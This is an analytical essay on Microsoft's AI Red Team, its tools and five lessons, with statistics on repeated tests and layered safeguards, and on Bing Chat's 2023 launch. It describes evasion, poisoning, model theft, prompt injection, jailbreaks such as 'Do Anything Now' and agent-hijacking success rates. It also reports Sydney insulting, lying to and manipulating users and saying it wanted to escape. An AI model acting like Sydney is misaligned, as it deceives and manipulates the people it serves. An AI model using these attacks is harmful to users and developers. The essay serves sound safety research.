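# Microsoft's AI Red Team and its 2023 account of its first five years

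## How the team began and what it published before 2023

Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the company's own AI systems to find their faults before customers or criminals do. Its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, described its work in *Microsoft AI Red Team building future of safer AI*, a post on Microsoft's security blog dated 7 August 2023. The post contains a short history of the team, five lessons about testing AI systems, and a list of guides and tools for readers who want to do their own testing.

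Siva Kumar wrote the post as advice for security professionals. He wanted to show them how attacking AI systems resembles the testing they already do and how it differs, and he hoped more organisations would take it up. He lists no faults that the team found in particular products, gives no failure rates and discusses no case in which testing missed something. He writes only of "the last several years". The five-year framing comes from WIRED's *Microsoft’s AI Red Team Has Already Made the Case for Itself*, an article published the same day, whose summary begins "Since 2018".

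### Red teaming and the attacks the team first studied

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker, or as a user who might trigger a failure, to find faults before others do. In a July 2024 Microsoft feature, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, Susanna Ray traces the name to Cold War exercises in which the US Defense Department had a red team play the Soviets and a blue team play the United States and its allies. Computer-security specialists adopted the term a few decades ago.

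Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, described how red teaming helps developers judge risk. They treated the risk of an attack as depending on its likelihood and the damage it would do. In their account, developers can estimate the damage by listing the threats to their own system, and an independent team that tries to break in provides evidence about the likelihood. This uses "likelihood" loosely, since a successful break-in proves that an attack is possible but doesn't show how often anyone will attempt it.

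The machine-learning systems that the team first studied mostly sorted or scored things, as a spam filter does. Rewording a junk email until the filter lets it through is an evasion attack. If the filter keeps learning from the mail it handles, an attacker can poison it by feeding it misleading examples until it learns the wrong rule. An attacker can also copy the filter, which is called model theft. Will Pearce, who led the red team's operations in 2021, explained in Microsoft's podcast episode *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit* how he had done this before joining the company. The filter he copied leaked its spam score in the header of every email. Pearce and his collaborators sent it the public collection of Enron emails, recorded the score for each one, and trained their own model to give the same scores. They then used the copy to work out which words the filter treated as good or bad.

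*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) collected experiments that quantified such attacks. In one, researchers corrupted 8% of the data behind a system that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and the dose changed by 75% for half the patients. In another, researchers copied a credit-risk model with 1,150 queries in ten minutes. The taxonomy, which Microsoft staff wrote with scholars at Harvard, has eleven kinds of deliberate attack. In seven of them, the attacker sends queries as any customer would, without breaking any access rule. A password does not stop these attacks, which is a good reason to treat the subject as a special branch of security.

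The same taxonomy lists six kinds of failure that can happen without an attacker, such as a system failing under conditions its developers never tested. The six do not include offensive or biased output.

### The founding date and an early exercise

Sources differ on whether the team was founded in 2018 or 2019. Siva Kumar gives 2018 in the 2023 post and in *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, his 2025 column for SC Media. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), which draws on an interview with him, gives 2019. Ray's feature gives 2018 on Microsoft's site but 2019 in a reprint by ABES, a Brazilian software trade association, so Microsoft may have changed the year after publication.

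An earlier account suggests why the team's start is hard to date. In June 2021, Hyrum Anderson, who led the work jointly with Siva Kumar, said on Security Unlocked, a podcast from Microsoft (2021), that he had joined about eighteen months earlier. By then, he said, Siva Kumar had already championed the effort inside the company for several years. Anderson said of his first months, "I was the red team." The most natural reading is that Siva Kumar's effort began in 2018, and that a team able to run whole operations by itself took until about 2020 to form.

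Siva Kumar also claims in his 2025 column to have started the industry's first red team focused on AI. In 2020, however, he and his colleagues credited Facebook with that and called the area unexplored by everyone else. The earlier statement deserves more weight because he made it closer to the events and had no reason to flatter Facebook.

The best-documented early exercise concerned Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Anderson recalls joining Azure's existing red team and telling them roughly what a machine-learning model would look like from inside a network. They found one, he worked out how to break it, and they completed the operation. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the team found a valid account and extracted data, as ordinary intruders do, and also crafted evasion examples, both offline and against the live service. AVID credits the exercise to the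 "Microsoft AI Red Team", but by Anderson's account it was Azure's existing red team working with him.

The target was a system that assigns hardware to customers' requests for computing power. According to SoS-VO's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, a summary of a press report on a talk by Anderson, the team built an offline replica and found inputs that could cause a denial of service. An attacker could place virtual machines (software computers that share physical hardware) so that one customer's activity slowed its neighbours. Siva Kumar said in 2023 that such findings had removed doubts inside Microsoft about the use of an AI red team.

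Drawing on a red-team exercise at Microsoft, Anderson (2021) reported in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* that access controls and permissions remained the most important protection for systems that rely on machine learning. This suggests that much of the useful advice an AI red team could give a product group was ordinary security advice.

### From interviews to tools

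For their 2020 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. At each, they spoke to a developer who built models and to whoever was responsible for security. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst considered such attacks "futuristic" and worried more about phishing and malware.

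The researchers write in their introduction that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools, and Microsoft later repeated that figure in two product announcements. Their findings give the count as 22 out of 25, because three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The introduction's figure is wrong, apparently because it adds those three to the 22, though the proportion barely changes (89% against 88%). The table of most-feared attacks also contains an error, since each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack but the answers add up to 29.

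The sample also included no startups, came mostly from the United States and Europe, and leaned towards security-sensitive fields. If anything, that last bias should have made the respondents better prepared than average, so the broad finding that they were unprepared still holds. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), which drew inspiration from the interviews, cites a separate study of 72 practitioners by Boenisch and colleagues that also found low awareness. More important for the later history, Siva Kumar and colleagues asked only about malicious attacks and explicitly excluded failures without an attacker.

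They closed with a list of what the industry lacked, and over the next two years Microsoft supplied several of the items. The first was a shared catalogue of attacks, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft announced in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). It had built the matrix with the non-profit research organisation MITRE and contributors from 11 organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. The matrix sets out attackers' tactics and techniques in the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional hacking methods, so that security analysts do not have to learn a new format. The accompanying *Case Studies Page* includes two of Microsoft's own exercises and the poisoning of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations and that the company had to suspend. The matrix has since grown into MITRE ATLAS.

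Microsoft justified the project by citing a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years, but its own specialists were more cautious. Pearce said in 2021 that attacking machine learning was "not really on the radar of attackers". Anderson distinguished people who evade a content filter by guesswork, often without knowing that it uses a model, from people who use algorithms from the research literature. He had not seen many of the second group outside laboratories. The increase Microsoft cited may have included attacks by the first group.

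The team next released Counterfit, a command-line program that automates attacks on AI models. Pearce, who came from conventional network hacking, had been writing a new script for every attack, and he built the program from those scripts. The user connects Counterfit to a model and picks a published attack algorithm, which repeatedly alters an input based on the model's output until the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Microsoft advertised three uses: attacks to evade or steal a model, repeated scans of many models for known weaknesses, and a log of each attack for the engineers who must fix the problem. Pearce described one test on expense claims, in which the attacker changes a digit on a $20 receipt so that the software accepts $30. Counterfit has no built-in defences, but Pearce argued for releasing it because "offense drives defense".

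Microsoft released Counterfit on 3 May 2021, although Siva Kumar writes in the 2023 post that the company "created and open sourced" it in 2020. On the day of the release, a Microsoft employee, JasonCohen1892 (2021), in *New Blog Post*, copied the opening of the announcement ("Today, we are releasing Counterfit") into a company forum. The hosts of Pearce's podcast interview give the same date. Pearce had then been at Microsoft for about nine months, so he may have written the first scripts in 2020.

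Microsoft published *Best practices for AI security risk management* in December 2021. It extended Counterfit to more kinds of input, added attacks that recover private training data, and introduced a risk assessment framework. The framework covers the life of an AI system from data collection to deployment, with threats and remedies for each step, so that an organisation can find gaps and track its progress. Microsoft reasoned that security teams who concentrate on academic attacks against models oversimplify the problem. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly complains that testers now hunt for flaws in single models and neglect the people and software around them. That complaint applies to Counterfit used by itself, but not to the Azure exercise, which started from an ordinary account and aimed at a whole service.

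In early 2023 Microsoft announced that MITRE's attack-simulation software would include Counterfit, and that it had worked on a security scanner with Hugging Face, a popular repository of AI models. The scanner grew out of an experiment in which the team played an attacker who knew nothing about AI and hid malware inside a model file by misusing a function meant for mathematical expressions. Microsoft called the group its "AI Security Red Team" and described its job entirely in security terms.

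### GPT-4 and the turn to responsible-AI harms

By August the team's job had widened to include responsible-AI harms. This is Microsoft's term for harmful output such as stereotyping, hateful content or encouragement of self-harm, whether or not anyone attacked the system. Anderson had already named fairness and ethics among the risks of machine learning in 2021, but his team handled security. Ray reports that Forough Poursabzi led separate research at Microsoft on the harms of generative models, and that the two groups then joined forces. Siva Kumar told WIRED that it took time to make the case for this dual mission.

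His later accounts describe a more abrupt change. The team got access to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. He wrote for SC Media that "the tooling, taxonomy and processes we had built did not work" and that "we had to start all over again". He told CSO Online in 2026 that the team's tool "broke". In 2019 he would have described his job as imitating hostile states and other advanced attackers, but now he also had to imitate "a teenager with a potty mouth".

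The new systems brought new terms. GPT-4 is a base model, and Bing Chat is an application, the product built around the model with its filters, instructions and data sources. The metaprompt, now usually called the system prompt, is the developer's standing instructions to the model. Prompt injection is text placed in the model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. In *Notes from Bing Chat*, Simon Willison says he coined that term in September 2022, years after the team began. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse. Microsoft also separates red teaming, which looks for kinds of failure, from measurement, which estimates how often a known kind occurs. Defence in depth means using several safeguards, so that one can stop what another misses.

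Siva Kumar does not specify which techniques failed, but Counterfit's design may explain why they did. Its algorithms had a definite goal, such as changing a label or score. A chatbot replies in open-ended text, so someone must first decide what counts as a failure, and the software must then recognise it. Attackers also had less need of algorithms. Siva Kumar writes that when the team scanned jailbreak forums, it found popular prompts such as "Do Anything Now" and none of the machine-generated strings that researchers had devised.

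Siva Kumar's account of a second start is good evidence that the team changed its methods and its idea of an attacker, since he was there and admitting that his tools failed does not obviously flatter him. It is weaker evidence that nothing carried over, and the 2025 and 2026 versions both come from him, so neither independently confirms the other. Pearce's interview counts against a clean break. By 2021 he had already used Counterfit to make language models produce racist remarks, and he was worried about the personal data that people could extract from GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor.

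In the 2023 post, Siva Kumar describes the same years as steady growth, from the Threat Matrix through Counterfit and the framework to a practice that "has evolved to take on a more expanded meaning". He was writing on a company blog that recommends those tools to customers, so he was unlikely to mention that they had failed on the newest systems. If his later account is roughly right, the team had worked with GPT-4 for less than two years when he published his lessons on generative AI, and it had spent most of the five years WIRED described on a different kind of system.

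## The five lessons and whether the reasoning holds

Each lesson in Microsoft's 2023 post is a single paragraph that makes a claim about testing AI systems and gives a short reason for it. Siva Kumar reports no before-and-after results for any product, so readers can check only the reasoning. Most of the advice is sound, though sometimes for a better reason than the one he gives.

### Testing a model and testing a product

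Before listing the lessons, Siva Kumar distinguishes between testing the base model and testing the application. Base model tests come early and show how people might misuse the model and the limits of its abilities. Its makers can use the findings to improve the next version or decide which products the model suits. Application tests cover everything the customer will use, which for Bing Chat meant the whole search experience, including its safety mechanisms.

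Testing only the model misses flaws in the software around it. Microsoft later described a video-processing AI application in which an outdated component could have let an attacker gain higher system privileges, a flaw that prompting the model alone would not have exposed. Model tests can also raise false alarms, because the product's filters may block the output that a test flags. In comments to CSO Online, Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne compared the model to an engine and advised testers to "red team the entire car".

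Testing only the finished product can also miss problems, because a filter can hide a weakness in the model. The weakness returns when somebody builds another product on the same model with a different filter. Microsoft's guide for developers, *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, therefore recommends testing the model before the safeguards go in and the product afterward. Without the earlier test, a developer who sees no failures can't tell whether the safeguard worked or had nothing to stop.

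### Security and social harms

The first lesson is that AI red teaming now covers responsible-AI harms as well as security. Siva Kumar told Ray that security, responsible AI and AI safety are "different facets of the same coin". He reasons that AI systems bring new vulnerabilities, such as prompt injection, and can also produce stereotypes or glorify violence. Testing for both kinds of problem gives "a single snapshot" of how attacks and ordinary use can compromise a system.

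That argument is good when one weakness can cause both kinds of harm. A prompt that overrides a chatbot's instructions might make it reveal private data or write abuse, and two separate teams could each find half of the problem. The argument is weaker for something like a model that keeps describing nurses as women, because there is no break-in to detect and experience of hacking networks doesn't help much. So the lesson gives a strong reason to look for both kinds of harm, but a weaker one to give one team the whole job. Microsoft responded by hiring more widely. CSO Online reports that by 2026 the team included a psychologist, a linguist and a specialist in bioweapons.

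The two kinds of finding also need different standards of proof. A tester who reads a secret file has clearly succeeded, but people disagree about what counts as stereotyping or hate speech. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) complain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that testers seldom write down their criteria. These researchers, all at Microsoft, reread ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test for breaches of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. Siva Kumar doesn't discuss how a team should report both kinds of finding together.

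### Ordinary users

The next lesson is that ordinary users can set off failures too. Siva Kumar writes that the testers of Bing Chat played regular users as well as attackers, because a chatbot can produce harmful content for people who never tried to get any. This lesson is separate from the one about kinds of harm, since an attacker may want hate speech and an ordinary user may stumble on someone else's private data.

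He gives no example of a failure that an ordinary user caused, but such cases exist. CSO Online reports that Air Canada's customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers. A customer who was not trying to attack the system relied on the policy, and the airline was taken to court and held responsible for what its chatbot had said.

Failures without an attacker are new to security red teams but not to software testing. In *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa recall the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. They argue that AI evaluators should build on the methods engineers have developed since then instead of inventing a parallel discipline. Their argument makes the change look smaller, but it doesn't contradict Siva Kumar, who compares AI red teaming only with traditional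 red teaming.

How a tester should find the failures that ordinary people will meet is less clear. A professional playing an ordinary user knows how the system works and hopes it will fail. Microsoft's guide sensibly suggests recruiting real users who had no part in building the product. It also suggests that people who test benign scenarios might need less time than those who play attackers. That is reasonable for failures that appear within minutes of normal use, but it looks backwards for rare ones. If ordinary conversations greatly outnumber attacks, a fault that appears in only one of many thousands of ordinary conversations can still reach a lot of people, and an afternoon of role-play will almost certainly miss it.

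### Systems that keep changing

Siva Kumar says AI systems change faster than traditional software. For instance, developers may rewrite the metaprompt after feedback. He concludes that teams should red-team a system several times and set up automated measurement and monitoring. He supports the claim about speed only with the words "in our experience" and gives no figures.

Even a product that changes slowly would need new tests if nobody could foresee the effect of a small change. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?*, a later training page that restates the five lessons, makes this argument. It says developers can understand the effects of a new metaprompt only by testing, because a model's replies are probabilistic. The conclusion is right, but the explanation is wrong. Dice are random too, and anyone can work out their odds. Developers need to test a new metaprompt because nobody can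 predict from its wording how it will change the odds of each reply, and that would be just as true of a model with no randomness.

Rerunning old tests is not enough either. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests that planted malicious instructions in the material an AI agent reads while it works for a user. The agent ran on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, which resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor had. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time, but red teamers then designed new attacks for the updated model, and the best of those succeeded 81% of the time. A developer with only the old tests would have thought the problem nearly solved. Automated measurement can show whether an old fault has come back, but someone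 has to look for new ones, so Siva Kumar was right to ask for both.

### Why one attempt is not enough

The fourth lesson is that testers must repeat the same test many times. Siva Kumar writes that in traditional red teaming, a technique used twice on the same input "would always produce the same output", though he softens "always" to "generally" in the next sentence. A generative model is designed to vary its answers, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the second.

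"Always" is wrong. Spring and Bawa point to race conditions, errors that appear only when a program's operations run in an unlucky order. The Therac-25 had one. The Stack reported in 2024 on another in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to servers remotely, which took an attacker about 10,000 attempts to exploit. Microsoft's training page still repeats "always" without the qualification. But the practical advice holds, because chance affects only a few faults in most software, while it can affect any reply from a chatbot.

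Repeating a prompt makes a rare failure much more likely to show up. If a prompt causes a failure with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that *n* tries all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, a figure chosen for illustration, a tester who tries the prompt once will miss the failure 99% of the time, while 100 tries will find it about 63% of the time and 300 tries about 95%.

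Now let *p* be 1 in 10,000. A thousand tests will miss the failure about nine times in ten, yet a million conversations would produce about 100 failures. If a thousand tests find no failures, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

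The formula assumes that every attack has the same chance of working, and real attacks don't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an older Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. CAISI found the same pattern when it tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, while the formula gives practically 100%.

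The likely reason is that the average combines attacks with very different success rates. If half the prompts in a set succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do, the average is 1%, but only about 43% of the prompts will succeed at least once in a hundred tries. If every prompt succeeded 1% of the time, about 63% would. The share of prompts that succeed at least once can also rise with little change in the average. Chouldechova and colleagues asked an older Llama model the same harmful questions 49 times under various settings. At most settings, about 20% of single tries succeeded. Turning up the randomness hardly changed that figure, but it gave a small chance of success to many prompts that previously had none, so more of them succeeded at least once.

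The formula also doesn't cover attacks that nobody has tried. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get an AI assistant to leak a secret by email, and every attempt failed. He was impressed, but warned that this doesn't guarantee protection against a more sophisticated attack.

### Why red teaming cannot replace measurement

Hundreds of tries at one prompt measure only how often that prompt succeeds. Red teamers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, so if 40 out of 200 tries succeed, it doesn't follow that a fifth of customers' conversations go wrong. Estimating that requires a sample that resembles real use and a fixed rule for what counts as a failure. In its guide, Microsoft warns readers not to treat examples from red teaming "as a metric for the pervasiveness of that harm". Chouldechova and colleagues describe such examples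 as a kind of "existence proof", meaning that they show a failure can happen.

Measurement has the opposite limit, since it counts only the failures someone has defined. In the guide, manual red teaming therefore comes first and supplies the list of harms to measure.

Measurement can also introduce errors. Three hundred tries at each of a thousand prompts give 300,000 replies, far too many for people to read, so a model usually judges them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two systems both fail half the time and an automated judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured failure rates are still 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the judge misses more real failures in the first and raises more false alarms in the second.

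Even a large test may contain no examples of a very rare failure. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each query will cause a failure, even if it hasn't yet done so. They fit a curve to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it to a larger number of queries. From 900 queries they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This is useful for deciding whether to release a product, but the method depends on people continuing to ask the kinds of questions in the test.

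### Several safeguards

Siva Kumar's last lesson is that fixing AI failures requires defence in depth. He compares them to phishing, which companies fight both by hardening computers and by detecting malicious links. He suggests classifiers that flag harmful content, guidance in the metaprompt, and limits on how far a conversation can drift.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a similar example with ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they coincide perfectly. The phishing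 comparison assumes independent failures, since there is little reason for a hardened computer and a link detector to fail together.

AI safeguards may tend to miss the same things. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested filters that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. When Yang paired a judge with a filter made of fixed text-matching rules, only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if the misses were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests why AI judges overlap. It reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

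On that evidence, combining a metaprompt with an AI classifier is riskier than it looks, because both depend on a language model reading the text correctly. A fixed cap on conversation length doesn't depend on that, but it helps only against failures that need a long conversation. Fixed rules can also miss cases they don't target. Yang's rule filter missed more than half of one such set, drawn from cloud computing. Yang also didn't test the filters against an attacker who adapted to them, and a determined one would search for attacks that pass every layer.

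Testing safeguards one at a time can therefore mislead. When Yang added rules to the rule filter, the filter's misses fell by a fifth, but the new rules stopped nothing more when three AI judges also checked the same actions. A developer needs to know how many attacks get past all the safeguards together, which is a reason to test the finished application. Siva Kumar doesn't explain how to choose safeguards that fail in different ways.

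## Bing Chat: the post's example and the record of its release

Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023, is the only product whose testing Siva Kumar describes in any detail. He writes in Microsoft's 2023 post that dozens of security and responsible-AI experts from across the company spent hundreds of hours probing it before release. Responsible-AI experts had already red-teamed GPT-4 itself. He writes that the findings informed the measurement of risks and led to safeguards before the product shipped.

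"Hundreds of hours" could be the group's total or the time each person spent. If it is the total, even 900 hours shared among two dozen people would be less than 38 hours each, about one working week, and would allow 900 hour-long conversations in all. If the figure is per person, the effort was far larger.

Siva Kumar also doesn't specify how many of these experts belonged to the AI Red Team. In October, Microsoft (2023) told the British government that it was still "implementing processes" to have the team test all its high-risk generative products consistently. Bing Chat is therefore an example of a company-wide effort, for which no single team deserves all the credit or blame.

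### How Microsoft tested the chatbot

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), last updated in April of that year, gives a fuller account. The work began in late summer 2022, when Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4 without any additional safeguards. They tried to make the model produce harmful replies and to learn what it could and couldn't do. A mixed team of experts then carried out "numerous rounds" of red teaming on Bing Chat itself, while other testers looked for faults without acting as attackers.

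Microsoft expected users to have millions of different kinds of conversations, so it also built a system to measure harmful content. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong. A second chatbot played the user and followed the templates as it talked to Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the transcripts using a set of guidelines. Microsoft had adapted these from the guidelines of its expert linguists and revised them until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with people's. Microsoft used the labels to score how well Bing avoided harmful content.

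Simulating whole conversations was a good idea, since single questions can't reveal whether a chatbot gets worse as a conversation goes on. But an expert writing templates for hate speech or self-harm would have had little reason to write one in which the chatbot declares its love for the user. Microsoft doesn't disclose how long the simulated conversations were, how many it ran or how often Bing failed.

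It is also unclear how much of this existed at launch, because the April document describes an "updated" system. Some version did exist, since Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, mentioned "bespoke measurement pipelines" among the pre-release work in a blog post that Semafor quoted in February 2023.

Microsoft's last precaution was to release the chatbot in stages. People had to join a waiting list and sign in with a Microsoft account. The company wanted to see how a limited number of people used and misused the chatbot before admitting more. It was changing the product daily in response to what it saw.

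### The launch and the limit on turns

The preview went wrong within days. In *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*, published by The Verge that June, Warren recalled that the chatbot insulted users, lied to them, sulked and claimed to identify its enemies. The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, which put the story on its front page. Mollman (2023) summarised it for Fortune in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reporting that the chatbot gave its name as Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine, and declared its love for Roose, who it claimed was "not happily married". Sydney was the code name Microsoft had given the chatbot years earlier.

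Microsoft responded the same month by limiting the length of conversations. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* gave the limit as five turns, each consisting of one user message and one reply. On 21 February Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at Microsoft, said that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model" and lead to a tone the company had not intended.

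Bing Chat's design suggests how this could happen. Bing sends GPT-4 each new user message along with the metaprompt, search results and the recent conversation. As the conversation grows, it takes up a larger share of the model's input, leaving a smaller share for Microsoft's instructions. A strange exchange then probably has more influence on the next reply, which may be stranger still. A cap on turns stops this build-up, but it also cuts short conversations that were going well. Warren wrote that Microsoft needed months to make long exchanges possible again without outbursts.

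The April document is clear that Microsoft learned "during the preview period" that very long chats could produce replies that were "repetitive, unhelpful, or inconsistent with new Bing's intended tone". This wording is mild, given that the replies included a declaration of love to a journalist.

In the 2023 post, Siva Kumar lists "limiting conversational drift" as one of the ways of "fixing failures found via AI red teaming" and doesn't mention the events of February. He may have meant the list only as general advice, but a reader who knew nothing else would assume that red teamers had found the drift in Bing Chat. According to Microsoft's own earlier account, the company learned about it after the public got access.

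### Warnings from India and from OpenAI

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". At least one person had already encountered very similar behaviour outside the lab.

On 23 November 2022, more than two months before the launch, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. According to Mollman, Gupta wrote that the chatbot "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta warned that the behaviour might be reported, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resemble the ones that Roose and others received. Another forum user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer-service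 representative who answered didn't seem to know what the chatbot was, and asked whether this was "a Bing issue".

After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, who led advertising and web services at Microsoft, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". According to Semafor, he later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. This partial correction left open how many complaints there had been and why nobody had passed them on.

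Microsoft said that Sydney was a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had been testing in India since late 2020. If so, Gupta's complaint doesn't prove that the launched version would behave the same way. But the complaint was specific and easy to test. Anyone who had read it could have asked the testers to compare the new chatbot to a robot, threaten to report it, and see what happened.

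In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft, urging it to move slowly in adding the unreleased GPT-4 to Bing. According to Warren's summary, OpenAI said it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange responses, and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* gives the phrase as "inaccurate or bizarre", but it relies on the same Wall Street Journal report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

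Neither summary mentions hostility or long conversations, so OpenAI may not have foreseen the particular failure Roose encountered. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want a delay, because ChatGPT competed with Bing. Microsoft had an incentive not to delay. The Wall Street Journal described Microsoft's executives as anxious about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched while Microsoft was starting to build OpenAI's models into Bing.

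### Whether Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval

The complaints from India matter more if the chatbot there was running on GPT-4, because the testers would have been using an early form of the product that Microsoft launched in February. In that case, Microsoft may also have bypassed a safety check that it later advertised.

That check was the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI ran together. In its October 2023 document for the British government, Microsoft says the companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff recorded how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, and the board examined that record. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product. It dates the board's processes to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models that had gone through them, but it doesn't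 say when GPT-4 was reviewed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, challenged this account in a June 2024 New York Times article, which the NZ Herald reprinted. He said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the tests through a series of reports that Bing was "acting strangely toward users", and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

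Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. He said the tests in India did not use GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. The mention of a predecessor is hard to reconcile with the October 2023 document, unless the companies had reorganised the board in the meantime.

Later reporting supports Kokotajlo's account. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025) summarises a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who also describes an unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* adds that one of OpenAI's independent directors heard of the test only from an employee, after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. In April 2026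 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a similar account in the New Yorker, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

The Indian newspaper Madhyamam reports in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) that Microsoft reversed its denial after the New Yorker investigation appeared and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The timing comes from this one second-hand report, so Microsoft may have made the admission earlier.

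The reported confirmation covers which model Microsoft used, but not whether the safety board had approved the test. The named witnesses on approval come from OpenAI's side and are not fully independent of one another. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who told the New Yorker that the episode was "kind of completely ignored", had joined Kokotajlo in a 2024 open letter criticising AI companies, including OpenAI. Still, several accounts agree that there was no approval, and the only specific denial came with a claim about the model that Microsoft has apparently withdrawn. Microsoft therefore probably ran the test without approval.

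None of this shows which model insulted Gupta. By November 2022, Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India for about two years and could have been using both older models and GPT-4 there.

### Whether Bing Chat is a bad example

The Decoder's *Microsoft explains how it's Red Teaming GPT-4 and other AI models*, an article about the 2023 post, objects that Microsoft chose Bing Chat "of all things" to illustrate extensive red teaming, although the chatbot had launched in an unsafe state and abused its users. The article concludes that Bing Chat didn't seem to have had extensive security testing.

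A lot of testing didn't prevent a conspicuous failure at launch, but the failure doesn't show that there was little testing or that it was useless. The red teamers may have found dozens of worse faults that Microsoft fixed before February, and nobody outside the company can compare the released chatbot with what it would have been without the testing. The Decoder also writes that Microsoft "intentionally" released an unsafe version, which goes further than the evidence. OpenAI's reported warning suggests that Microsoft knew odd replies were likely, but not that it expected the ones Roose received.

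Microsoft's best defence is that a limited preview exists to find what testers miss. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab", as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. He was right. Testers can miss a rare failure even after hundreds of attempts, and the public will always try things that a few dozen experts did not. The preview also worked in that Microsoft found the problem and capped conversations within the month.

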